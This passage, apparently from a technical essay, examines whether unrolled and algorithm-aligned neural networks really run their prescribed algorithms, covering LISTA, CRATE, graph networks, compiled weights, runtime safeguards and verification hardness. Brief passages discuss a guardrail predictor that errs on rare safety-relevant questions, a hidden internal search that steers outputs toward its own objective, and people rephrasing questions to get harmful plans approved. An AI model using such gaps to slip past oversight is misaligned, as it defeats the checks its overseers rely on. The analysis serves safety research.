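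Distance from $\Theta_0$ is easy to calculate, but a small distance does not guarantee a small change in the algorithm. In the two-variable sparse recovery example, raising a single threshold from 0.1 to 0.6 made a layer solve a different problem. Zhang and colleagues say only that their trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation. They also argue that ordinary training creates a gap between unrolled networks and their original algorithms, but they do not measure the gap in those networks.

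### How to measure faithful execution

A network executes an algorithm faithfully if it reaches the answer through the same intermediate states and operations as the algorithm. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) proposes three ways to check for this.

The easiest test is to run the network on longer inputs than it saw in training, as CLRS-30 does. If it fails, it departs from the algorithm somewhere, though the departure may be as small as the soft count in Mohsenvand's experiment. Success is weaker evidence, because several algorithms may solve the same problem at every length.

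A closer check is to look for the algorithm's intermediate states inside the network. A network that runs Bellman–Ford should hold each node's current distance after each step, perhaps in different units. Researchers usually train a decoder to read these values from the network's vectors, but a decoder can also compute a value the vectors do not contain. Saldyt and Kambhampati found "a surprising amount of computation" in the decoders of standard benchmark networks.

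The most demanding of the three compares the mechanisms themselves. In a graph attention network, each node gives a weight to every neighbour's message, so an inspector can check whether a node gives most weight to the neighbour that Bellman–Ford would use to set that node's new distance.

To find out whether the network uses the states it contains, a researcher has to change one partway through a run.

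### Unrolled networks that wander

In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) made such a change to a network that unrolls gradient descent. The task was least squares, which is the LASSO without its sparsity penalty. Each layer subtracted the output of a small network from the current estimate. The training loss measured only the distance between the last layer's estimate and the true minimum.

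Gradient descent moved steadily towards the minimum. The trained network moved in seemingly random and even opposite directions, then jumped close to the minimum in the last one or two layers. When Hadou and colleagues added noise at the third step, gradient descent still reached the minimum, but the network ended farther from it than it had started. They concede that such noise is unlikely in practice, but they argue that the network does not behave like the algorithm it unrolls.

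An example with one variable shows how training can produce this. Suppose the task is to minimise $\tfrac12(y-x)^2$, so the answer is $y=x$. Gradient descent with a step size of one half repeats

$$y\leftarrow\tfrac12y+\tfrac12x .$$

If $x$ is 8 and the estimate starts at 0, the next three estimates are 4, 6 and 7. Now let training choose both coefficients in each of three layers:

$$y\leftarrow a_\ell\,y+b_\ell\,x .$$

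One solution sets every $a_\ell$ to 1 and the three values of $b_\ell$ to −2, −1 and 4. The estimates are then −16, −24 and 8. The last one is exact, and would be for any $x$, because the values of $b_\ell$ add up to 1. This network therefore has a lower loss on the final output than gradient descent does.

Suppose we add 2 to the first estimate in each case. Gradient descent then ends at 7.5, so the disturbance has shrunk to 0.5. The trained network ends at 10, so the disturbance is still 2.

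The layers in the least-squares experiment could compute almost anything, so it is not very surprising that they strayed from the algorithm. LISTA is a fairer test because its layers have the form of ISTA steps. Hadou and colleagues trained a ten-layer LISTA on 32,000 small greyscale photographs, using LASSO solutions from 10,000 steps of ISTA as targets. The final estimates were almost exactly right. But the distance to the solution hardly changed across the intermediate layers, and nearly all the progress came in two layers, so the fifth layer's output was not the result of five successive improvements. The sum of the estimate's absolute values, which the LASSO penalises, barely moved between the first layer and the ninth. Training the layers one at a time gave a similar pattern.

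This also hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the photographs and recomputed the correct solutions, LISTA's error grew much faster than the error of a version trained to make progress at every layer.

Some unrolled networks stay closer to their algorithm. Chen and colleagues found that the weights of their 16-layer LISTA moved towards the conditions that convergence requires. Hadou and colleagues also tested a five-layer network that fills in the missing centre of a photograph of a face. Each layer takes a gradient step, converts the image to a code, shrinks the code and converts it back. The image improved gradually from layer to layer, as it would under the algorithm, even though the loss scored only the final output. However, the size of the code went up and down when it should have fallen steadily.

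### The dispute over CRATE

CRATE's designers checked whether its layers work as intended. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, they took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and averaged two measurements over 1,000 images. After each attention step, they measured the coding rate $R^c$, which falls as the tokens in each group become more compact. After each ISTA step, they measured the share of nonzero entries.

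Both measures fell from layer to layer in most cases. The main exception was the share of nonzero entries in the last layer, which the designers attribute to the final classifier. An untrained network did much worse on both measures and improved with training. The longer paper with the same title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, reports the same trends for networks of three other sizes. Buchanan and colleagues cite the result in their 2026 textbook as evidence that CRATE learns good features by optimising its objective.

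Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, came to a less favourable result. They trained 12-layer CRATE networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and measured the whole objective with its sign reversed:

$$\lambda\|Z\|_0+R^c(Z;U)-R(Z),\qquad \lambda=0.1 .$$

A layer that works as designed should lower this number. In untrained networks, it fell at almost every one of the first nine layers and then rose. It increased at every layer as training went on. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress the tokens too much, and that training partly reverses this so that the tokens keep information the classifier needs.

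The two groups measured different things. The designers left out $R$, the term in the objective that increases as the tokens spread out, so a layer can improve both of their measurements while making the full objective worse. Suppose the tokens are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the subspaces are the two axes and $\epsilon$ is 1. If a layer erases the second token by replacing it with $(0,0)$, $R^c$ falls from 0.41 to 0.20 and the number of nonzero entries falls from two to one. But $R$ also falls, from 0.69 to 0.35, and the combined measure gets worse, rising from −0.09 to −0.04.

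The designers also mostly compared layers within one trained network, whereas Hu and colleagues report an increase at a fixed layer as training proceeds. The measure could rise at every layer during training and still fall from layer to layer in the trained network.

The designers found that training made the layers better at compressing and sparsifying, but Hu and colleagues found that it made the whole objective worse. The missing term could explain this conflict, as could the different photographs and network sizes. Reporting all three terms separately for the same trained network would help settle the question, but neither group does this.

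Even a steady fall in $R^c$ from layer to layer would not prove that each attention step compresses, because each layer's $R^c$ is measured with different subspaces. A better test would measure $R^c$ just before and after a step, using the same subspaces. Hu and colleagues did this in a simplified, untrained network with only attention steps, and all 12 steps raised $R^c$.

This happens because CRATE leaves out the term of the derived step that shrinks the old tokens, and only adds the output of attention. Suppose there is a single token with the value 1 on a single axis, so $R^c$ is 0.35. A true gradient step of size 1 moves the token to 0.5 and lowers $R^c$ to 0.11. In CRATE, a lone token gives all its attention to itself, so the step adds the token to itself, which moves it to 2 and raises $R^c$ to 0.80.

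Restoring the shrinking term would leave this token at 1, with no compression. Buchanan and colleagues note that their approximation is meaningful only when the tokens are small, which normalisation can enforce in practice. But without the shrinking term, the example's single token doubles regardless of its size.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step does some of the compressing that attention fails to do. If so, attention works against its stated purpose and another part of the layer compensates, but neither can be seen by measuring the whole layer. A falling measure also need not reflect anything the network has learned, since the untrained networks lowered the full objective for nine layers with random weights.

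Hu and colleagues went on to compare four versions of the attention step on CIFAR-10.

| Attention step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As derived | 76.9% |
| Sign reversed, so that it compresses | 81.5% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.5% |
| Separate learned output matrix, as in the standard CRATE | 86.7% |

Changing the step so that it compresses raised accuracy by almost five points, which is some evidence that the objective is useful. Across 64 trained networks, those with a lower combined measure tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. But the two most accurate versions use output matrices that the derivation does not justify. The standard CRATE is one of them, so it departs from its derivation before training begins.

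### Trained networks compared with compiled ones

Nobody knows exactly what weights a faithful CRATE should have. For some graph algorithms, however, Saldyt and Kambhampati built compiled networks, whose weights come directly from a program and make the network run the algorithm exactly. About 500 weights are enough for Bellman–Ford. Each node holds four numbers: its distance so far, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its route, and its own label. Attention selects the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance.

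They also compiled breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from the start, one ring of neighbours at a time. They trained networks on a third algorithm, depth-first search, without presenting a compiled version. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up to the most recent node with an unvisited neighbour.

On the map with roads S–A, S–B, A–B and A–C, a breadth-first search from S reaches A and B together, then C. A depth-first search that takes towns in alphabetical order goes from S to A, then to B, back to A and then to C. It reaches B through A even though S has a direct road to B.

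Saldyt and Kambhampati trained at least 128 graph attention networks on each algorithm, using graphs of up to 16 nodes. The table gives their accuracy on larger graphs.

| Algorithm | Average with hints | Best network with hints | Average without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.5% |

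All three were about 99% accurate on graphs of the sizes used in training. The depth-first networks had therefore learned a procedure that worked almost perfectly on graphs of up to 16 nodes but failed on larger ones, and testing only on the training sizes would not have revealed the failure.

Removing the hints did not hurt performance, which is consistent with the other results on CLRS-30. The benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because the averages with hints for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford include some runs with less favourable settings.

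The networks trained with hints predicted those hints accurately only in the early steps. Their attention patterns slightly resembled those of the compiled networks at first, then diverged. This was true even for breadth-first search, where the answers were nearly perfect. Across the trained networks, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relation between answer accuracy and either measure of faithfulness.

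Both measures have weaknesses. A network might track which nodes it has reached even if its decoder cannot output them, as Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge. A different attention pattern also does not prove that the algorithm is different, because the compiled weights are only one way to implement it. But when both measures diverge from the algorithm, correct answers are poor grounds for assuming that the network still runs it.

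For Bellman–Ford, part of the problem was the network's design. The algorithm adds road lengths to distances, but in the standard graph attention network, the lengths affect how much weight a message gets and are not part of the message. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the trained networks either pass the lengths through the attention weights or leave the addition to the decoder. Including the lengths in the update raised average accuracy from 86.6% to 90.7% but barely changed the best result. The standard network got most answers right with no natural place for the algorithm's central step, although researchers commonly describe such networks as well aligned with Bellman–Ford.

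Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained very small networks, with four numbers per node like the compiled ones, from 1,024 random starting points. Even with the improved design, the best network for Bellman–Ford reached only 89%, although perfect weights exist for a network of this size.

When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train compiled networks, whose weights already ran the algorithm perfectly, average accuracy fell from 100% to just over 80%, and the result depended heavily on the order of the training examples. Ordinary training can therefore lead a network away from an algorithm it already runs, which is direct evidence of the gap that Zhang and colleagues describe.

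### Does training favour parallel algorithms?

Saldyt and Kambhampati hypothesize that depth-first search is so much harder to learn than breadth-first search because training by gradient descent works best for algorithms in NC. NC is the class of problems that many processors working together can solve very quickly, in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Breadth-first search belongs to this class because it can process a whole ring of nodes at once. Depth-first search probably does not, because each move depends on the moves before it.

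Graph networks are plausibly biased toward parallel algorithms because they update every node at once. To run a sequential algorithm, they must learn to leave almost everything unchanged at each step. Transformers may have the same bias. Saldyt and Kambhampati cite *ALTA* (2024), in which Peter Shaw and colleagues studied transformers trained to tell whether a list contains an odd number of ones. The transformers behaved as though they added up the whole list at once, although the method that works at every length is to go through the list item by item.

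The hints for depth-first search are also longer and more complicated than those for breadth-first search, so Saldyt and Kambhampati ran a control for each difference. They rewrote the breadth-first hints to add one neighbour at a time, which made them much longer, but accuracy was still 92.9%. They then cut the depth-first hints down to the same kinds of information as the breadth-first ones, and accuracy stayed at 11.7%.

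The second control is convincing, but the first is weaker than it looks. Breadth-first search is still a parallel problem when the hints are sequential, and the networks can solve it without hints. The first control therefore shows that long hints do little harm, but not that the networks can follow a long sequence of steps.

Saldyt and Kambhampati call their hypothesis preliminary. It rests on only three algorithms and may apply mainly to this type of network. Mohsenvand's average of 97.20% across the 30 CLRS algorithms, which include depth-first search, means that none scored below 16% and at most one came close to that.

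If the hypothesis is right, belief propagation should be fairly easy to learn, because it can update all its messages at once. A long proof, where each line depends on earlier ones, would be harder, and a network trained to follow it might learn a shortcut instead. But breadth-first search is parallel too, and the networks that learned it well showed little sign of executing it faithfully.

### What an aligned design is evidence of

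When a network's design matches an algorithm, an inspector can usually conclude that some setting of the weights runs the algorithm, at least approximately. According to the theory of algorithmic alignment, the network should also need fewer examples to learn the right answers. But the inspector can't tell from either point whether training found such a setting.

An inspector can also rely on anything that holds for every setting of the weights, such as the guarantee about BPNN-D's fixed points. That guarantee is valuable because it rules out many things the network might otherwise do, whereas the guarantee that a CRATE layer contains an attention step and a ReLU rules out very little.

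Where the design lets training change what the network computes, the prescribed algorithm is only a hypothesis about what the trained network does. The hypothesis is useful because it predicts what each layer should contain. For example, Hadou and colleagues could tell that most of LISTA's layers were making no progress because they knew what ISTA would have done.

A failed test does not mean that a network has goals. The wandering networks and CRATE departed from their algorithms for ordinary reasons, such as a loss that scored only the final output or a derivation that dropped a term. But premise 3 is about the procedure the network carries out, so an argument about the prescribed algorithm does not apply to a network that does not follow it.

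## Ways to hold a network to its algorithm

Ordinary training does not penalise a network for departing from its algorithm as long as the final answers are right. Researchers have tried to prevent such departures by training every layer to make progress, by checking each step as the network runs, by limiting what passes from one step to the next, and by setting the weights directly from a program. The guarantees get stronger in roughly that order, but the designer also has to know more about the solution in advance.

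### Training every layer to make progress

Hadou and colleagues found that the estimates of unrolled networks don't move steadily toward the answer, so they added a condition on each layer to the training. One version requires each layer to reduce the average distance from the correct answer by at least a fixed proportion. In the one-variable example where the answer is 8, the trained network's estimates went from 0 to −16, −24 and 8, at distances of 8, 24, 32 and 0 from the answer. The first two layers violate the condition because they increase the distance. Gradient descent, with distances of 8, 4, 2 and 1, satisfies it. Hadou and colleagues also add random noise between layers during training, so that no layer can rely on the exact path taken by the earlier ones.

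Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, extend the idea to problems with limits, where the task is to minimise a cost $f_0(x)$ while keeping every entry of $f(x)$ at or below zero. A classical method called dual ascent puts a price $\lambda$ on breaking each limit and repeats two steps:

$$x\leftarrow\arg\min_x\big[f_0(x)+\lambda^{\top}f(x)\big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta f(x)\big).$$

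Suppose we minimize $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ subject to $x\le1$, with $\eta=\tfrac12$. When the multiplier is 0, the best $x$ is 3, which exceeds the limit by 2, so the multiplier rises to 1. The best $x$ is then 2, followed by 1.5 and 1.25, with the violation halving each time.

Hadou and Ribeiro's method, constrained dual unrolling, uses two networks. One estimates the best $x$ for given prices, and the other updates the prices, calling the first network at each of its layers. Every layer is a small graph neural network that could compute almost anything, so the formulas of dual ascent appear nowhere in the design. The connection to the algorithm comes from the training conditions. For the network that estimates $x$, the condition on layer $k$ is

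$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\mathcal L(x_k)\|\ \le\ \alpha\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\mathcal L(x_{k-1})\| ,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the sum in square brackets above and $x_k$ is the layer's estimate. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so its size measures the remaining error. In the experiments on quadratic programs $\alpha$ was one half. A similar condition makes the other network reduce the violation of the limits. Each condition has its own weight in the loss, and this weight grows for as long as the layer fails the condition.

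Training on a finite sample cannot guarantee that every condition holds exactly. The theory behind the method says that each one holds to within a small error $\zeta$ with probability $1-\delta$. If 16 layers each had an independent 95% chance, all of them would hold only 44% of the time. Hadou and Ribeiro therefore proved a bound that tolerates failures. If $V_k$ is the remaining error after layer $k$ and $M$ is its largest possible value, then

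$$\mathbb E[V_K]\ \le\ (1-\delta)^K\alpha^K\,\mathbb E[V_0]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big(\zeta+\frac{\delta M}{1-\delta}\Big).$$

The first term goes to zero as layers are added. The second is a floor, which is 0.04 if $\alpha$ is one half, $\zeta$ and $\delta$ are 0.01, and $M$ is 1. Failures do not accumulate, because later layers shrink the errors left by earlier ones. The floor rises with the difference between the prices in use and those in training.

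All of this holds on average over problems, not for each problem, as Hadou and Ribeiro state. Suppose a layer reduces the error from 1 to 0.4 on nine problems in ten and raises it to 1.4 on the tenth. The average is 0.5, so the layer meets the condition. LawZero worries about a Predictor that goes wrong only on rare questions that matter for safety, and an average provides very little information about those.

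Hadou and Ribeiro tested the method on quadratic programs, which minimize a quadratic function under linear constraints. Each had 1,000 variables and 812 constraints. The table gives averages over 100 new problems. They stopped the standard solver OSQP after it had run for as long as the networks.

| Method | Gap from the best cost | Average violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks with layer conditions | 4.28% | 0.024% | 1.40% |
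| The same networks without conditions | 3.30% | 0.553% | 11.97% |
| Plain graph neural network | 0.59% | 0.188% | 5.03% |
| OSQP | 0.39% | 0.059% | 2.49% |

The conditions cut the average violation by a factor of 23 but made the objective value slightly worse. With them, the errors fell steadily from layer to layer; without them, the errors oscillated. On problems larger than those in training, the constrained networks stayed about as accurate, while OSQP became less accurate as the problems grew, even with six times the running time. At 10,000 variables, OSQP needed 8.1 seconds to match what the networks achieved in half a second. That comparison was with classical solvers, so it doesn't isolate what the conditions contributed.

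Even when this approach works, it is limited evidence for premise 2, that the trained network still carries out the prescribed procedure. The conditions hold the network to the algorithm's rate of progress but not to its method, and many different procedures can halve an error.

The same is true, more obviously, of transformers. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, read a provisional answer from every layer with one shared decoder and required its average loss to fall by a set fraction each time:

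$$\mathbb E[\text{loss after layer } l]\ \le\ (1-\alpha_l)\,\mathbb E[\text{loss after layer } l-1].$$

They applied this to RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, trained to judge whether film reviews were favourable. After ordinary training the loss stayed high until the last few layers, with a spike at the nineteenth, whereas with the condition it fell smoothly. Accuracy with the condition was about the same on inputs like those seen in training, and it dropped more slowly as they added noise to the text's internal representation. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with and without the condition. A judge model rated the constrained version's answers better 50% of the time on clean inputs and 70% of the time on very noisy ones.

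In nine comparisons on removing noise from video, the constrained transformer did better in five, about equally well in three and slightly worse in one. The guarantee again holds only on average, and only as the number of layers approaches infinity. Most of these transformers were not derived from any algorithm, so although a steadily falling loss makes them more robust, an inspector has no procedure to compare them with.

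### Replacing bad steps

A condition imposed during training can fail on a particular input without anyone noticing. A safeguard tests each learned step while the network runs and replaces it with a classical step if it fails.

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, start from a classical algorithm that repeats a step $T$ and stops moving once it reaches a solution. The distance $\|y-T(y)\|$ that a classical step would move an estimate $y$ is therefore a measure of error that anyone can compute without knowing the answer. At each layer, the network proposes a new estimate $y$, and the program accepts it if

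$$\|y-T(y)\|\le\alpha\mu .$$

Otherwise, the program discards $y$ and takes a classical step from the previous estimate. The number $\alpha$ is just below 1, and $\mu$ is a reference value calculated from earlier distances, such as their running average.

A strict safeguard can keep a network from reaching a correct final answer because the steps towards it look bad. This happens with the one-variable network when gradient descent is the classical algorithm. A classical step from 0 would move 4, so $\mu$ starts at 4. The network outputs −16, from which a classical step would move 12. The program rejects −16 and moves to 4 instead. If $\mu$ then drops to 2, the latest distance, the network's next two outputs are also rejected, and the final estimate is 7. Without the safeguard, the same network reached 8 exactly. Heaton and colleagues recommend letting $\mu$ lag behind the current error, so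 that estimates can get worse for a step or two.

For convex problems under mild conditions, the estimates provably approach the set of solutions whatever the learned steps propose. The program continues with classical steps after the trained layers run out. This guarantee holds for every input and all values of the weights, so it is much stronger than a guarantee about average performance. But it applies only in the limit and puts no bound on the error after 10 or 20 layers, the small number that makes an unrolled network worth using. If a problem has several solutions, the learned steps can also influence which one the estimates approach, as with the fixed points of BPNN-D, the belief propagation network with a learned damping operator.

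In practice the safeguard rarely intervened. Heaton and colleagues trained ALISTA, the version of LISTA with a precomputed matrix, on signals with about 10% nonzero entries, then tested it on signals with twice as many nonzero entries, which were also larger. The network diverged on its own but converged with the safeguard, which intervened at only three steps. On a least-squares problem restricted to nonnegative answers, the safeguard never intervened, even on unfamiliar data.

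*Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) describes safeguards as possibly conservative and argues that relying on classical steps limits what a method can learn. Some designers accept that limit willingly. Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki (2026), in *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, keep the classical algorithm in charge and use learning for two numbers. A conjugate gradient method moves in a direction $d$ that combines the steepest way downhill with the previous direction, and a formula sets the share of the previous one. A small network suggests that share only when the formula fails or progress stalls, and another suggests a step length after the usual search for one fails. Whatever share the network suggests, the program adjusts it if necessary so that

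$$g^{\top}d\le-\delta\|g\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|d\|\le\kappa\|g\| ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ and $\kappa$ are fixed numbers. Every direction therefore leads downhill and is never too long, at each step and not just in the limit. On 480 test problems, the learned suggestions made all six versions of the method more robust, although they took longer to run.

A similar safeguard for a network that predicts probabilities would need a classical step that can test the network's estimates with little compute and serve as a reliable fallback. On a factor graph, one step of belief propagation could provide the test, but belief propagation may never converge when the graph has loops, so it would not be a reliable fallback. The test also checks only the proposed estimate, so if several estimates would pass, a search process inside the network could still choose among them according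 to its own objective.

### Allowing only a fixed list of states

Under training conditions and safeguards alone, the network can pass any numbers from one step to the next. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) prevent this by making their graph network put every node and edge into one of a fixed list of states after each step. Only the choice of state goes forward. If the scores for two states are 0.93 and 0.07, the next step receives 1 and 0. Small errors therefore cannot build up over many steps, and the vectors cannot carry extra information.

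The network also uses hard attention, so each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. This avoids the dilution of attention that Mohsenvand found on large inputs.

Quantities such as road lengths do not fit into a short list of states, so the network stores them separately. They can break ties when the states alone do not determine which neighbour a node attends to. The network can change them only through fixed operations, such as keeping a number, adding one to it, or sending it to a neighbour to be added. On the map with roads S–B of length 1 and B–A of length 2, the network would use the states to select the operation that sets A's distance to B's distance plus the length of the road between them, and ordinary arithmetic would compute 1 + 2.

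Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network with hints on six problems, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and shortest paths, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. It got every answer right on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, and a single network trained on all six problems did equally well. An earlier design, the Pointer Graph Network, got 98.5% of nodes right in breadth-first search on the largest graphs, but made at least one mistake on essentially every graph. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discrete states from their network, it did no better than the earlier designs.

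The perfect scores on depth-first search are also relevant to Saldyt and Kambhampati's hypothesis that training favours parallel algorithms. A graph network can evidently learn this sequential algorithm when its states are discrete and hints guide every step.

Because there are finitely many states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check every possible transition, which extends the guarantee from the tested graphs to all graphs. The check applies to a finished network and doesn't guarantee that training will find the right transitions. Without hints, training failed to find them even for breadth-first search, the easiest case, where no network got a perfect score. The best networks used their states to number the rings of nodes around the start, so a network with $k$ states went wrong beyond the $k$th ring.

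The restrictions also reduce what the network can compute in one step. With hard attention, for example, a node cannot average its neighbours' values at once. Belief propagation needs sums of products over a factor's table, so a designer would have to add those operations for a discrete network to run it.

### The insertion-sort study

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (September 2026) shows how much a designer may have to supply. Konstantinos Mylonas and Thrasyvoulos Spyropoulos first trained the standard CLRS-30 network on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers. The loss on the final output fell quickly, but the loss on the hints hardly improved.

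After every step, they then applied the decoder that reads the final answer. If the network were following insertion sort, the decoded list should become sorted only near the end. The table compares 64 lists.

| After step | Lists that the decoder reads as sorted | Lists that insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

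Half the lists were readable as sorted at step 4, ten steps before insertion sort finished any of them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour. They point out that an early reading does not show which procedure the network uses instead of insertion sort, since the decoder normally runs only at the end. The decoder may also do some of the sorting, but it cannot be doing all of it, because only five lists were readable after two steps.

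Their replacement follows the textbook version of insertion sort, including the swaps between neighbours that the benchmark leaves out. To insert the 3 in the list 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, the algorithm compares it with 5 and swaps them, does the same with 4, then compares it with 2 and stops. In the network, each position has a number and one of six states, which mark, for example, the item being moved, the item to its left and the item next in line. After a swap, the marks move one place to the left.

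When the insertion ends, the next item in line has to become the moving item. That item may be far from the last comparison, and positions exchange messages only with their neighbours, so Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a virtual node that collects information from every link in the list and sends a summary to every position.

They trained this network only on lists of 16 numbers. It sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, with every intermediate state correct. This worked only when they also trained the virtual node directly to signal whether the current insertion had ended. Without that training, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16. The information was available to the virtual node, but training on the correct states and numbers alone did not lead the network to use it.

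The designers had to supply all of the following:

- the arrangement of the list as a chain, so that numbers can move only between neighbours
- the result of every comparison between neighbours, as a single bit
- the six states and their meanings
- a separate mechanism for exchanging numbers
- the correct states and numbers after every step of training
- the virtual node, and the correct value of its signal

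The network learned when to swap after a comparison and how to then move the marks. A programmer could write those rules in a few lines, and the designers already had to know them to produce the training data.

The perfect scores are also evidence only about the lengths tested. Unlike Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network, this one uses soft attention within each step, and the virtual node spreads its attention over every link in the list. The relevant link's share could shrink on much longer lists, so a network that succeeds on 128 numbers might still fail on 10,000.

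### Compiling the weights

A designer who knows every rule of an algorithm can write the rules into a network's weights instead of training it. Saldyt and Kambhampati write a short program that lists what each node stores, how it updates those values and how it selects a neighbour. A compiler then turns each line into entries in the network's matrices. The resulting network is guaranteed to follow the algorithm, in its intermediate steps as well as its answer, on every input for which the arithmetic is precise enough.

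Compiling an algorithm into a network's weights guarantees that the network follows it only while the weights stay unchanged. When training continued, accuracy fell to just over 80% on average, though runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, and some stayed at or near 100%. Saldyt and Kambhampati report that Honghua Zhang and colleagues had earlier seen further training lead a transformer away from a compiled logic procedure too.

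Training can damage a network that is already perfectly accurate, because perfect accuracy does not mean zero loss. A network that gives the right option 90% of the probability still has some loss, so training keeps adjusting its weights, and each adjustment depends on a small random batch of examples. Compiled networks are especially sensitive to these adjustments because they keep all their information in a few numbers. In the compiled Bellman–Ford network, one number per node holds the whole distance, and a small change to the weight that updates it affects every later step. Saldyt and Kambhampati also found that the loss rose more gently around the weights of trained networks than around those of compiled ones, so a trained network can still work after small changes that would spoil a compiled one.

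Freezing the weights prevents the damage, but a frozen network cannot improve on its program. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest compiling hard-to-learn algorithms into one part of a larger network and training the rest. An inspector could then be sure what the compiled part does with its inputs, but the trained part would determine those inputs and how the result is used.

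## What can be proved about such a network

A compiler guarantees what a compiled network does, but someone has to prove what a trained network does after it has been trained. The proof may cover all possible weights or only the weights that training produced, and it may cover every input or only typical ones.

### Guarantees by design, by verification and by statistics

A guarantee by design holds for every value of the weights. One example is the result about BPNN-D's fixed points. Another is that in a graph network with $k$ layers, a node's output can depend only on nodes at most $k$ links away. On the map with roads S–A, S–B, A–B and A–C, a one-layer network's answer for C cannot depend on anything about S or B. Such guarantees usually do not determine most of what the network computes.

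Verification proves that a network with one finished set of weights has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Because it uses the actual weights, it can establish much more than a proof that doesn't. Further training changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies.

A statistical guarantee covers inputs drawn at random from some distribution. The bound that Adiga and colleagues proved for neural decoders is one example, and it grows in proportion to the number of parity checks each bit belongs to and with the square root of the signal's length. The layer conditions of Hadou and Ribeiro are also statistical, since each holds only with a certain probability. Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* that a network with such a guarantee can still perform arbitrarily badly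 on a particular problem. The guarantee also assumes that new problems are drawn independently from the training distribution, which is often unrealistic.

Random testing can miss errors that a predictor makes only on rare questions. If the predictor answers 10,000 random questions without an error, an inspector can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But if only one question in a million concerns a plan that the guardrail should stop, the sample has a 99% chance of containing no such question. In use, the questions may also not be random, because someone who wants a harmful plan approved can keep rephrasing the question. An argument that the predictor is not an agent therefore needs a guarantee from its design or from verification.

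### Why general networks are hard to verify

Most verification research concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

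A clever method might skip most of these patterns, but there is a good reason to think that no method can always do so. ReLU units can express logic puzzles. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, the unit

$$\max(0,\ c-a-b)$$

outputs 1 when the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" is false, and 0 when it is true. A network with one such unit for each clause can add up the outputs, and the total is zero only if every clause is true. Further units can penalise inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that the total never reaches zero then means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every puzzle. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) uses a reduction from such puzzles to show that finding an input with a specified kind of output is NP-complete, even for very simple networks. A bad input is easy to confirm once someone has found it.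 The hard part is showing that there is none.

Verification does not get much easier with a smaller network or a smaller set of inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is hard even with one hidden layer and one output number. It remains hard for any set of inputs that contains even a tiny region of the input space, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer itself.

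A network with few inputs has fewer patterns to check. With $d$ inputs and $\ell-1$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, the number of linear pieces grows at most in proportion to $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. For ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, that expression is $10^{40}$. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible general method, assuming a widely believed conjecture about how long logic puzzles take to solve.

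These theorems describe the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. A restricted design can also remove the difficulty. One standard measure of how sharply a network's output reacts to small changes in its input is NP-hard to compute in general, but Froese and colleagues can compute it quickly for networks whose output is a convex function of the input.

### Verifying a solver's steps

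Unrolled networks have more structure to exploit, especially when training sets only a few numbers. Suppose the task is to minimise $\tfrac12a(y-y^*)^2$, where the curvature $a$ can be anything from 1 to 4. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the error by $1-\alpha a$, so two steps multiply it by

$$(1-\alpha_1a)(1-\alpha_2a).$$

With both step sizes at 0.4, the best choice if they have to be equal, the remaining error can be as much as 36% of the original. If training produces step sizes of 0.69 and 0.28 instead, an inspector can check this one formula over the whole range of $a$ and prove that the remaining error is never more than about 22%. The proof covers infinitely many problems and uses only the two learned step sizes.

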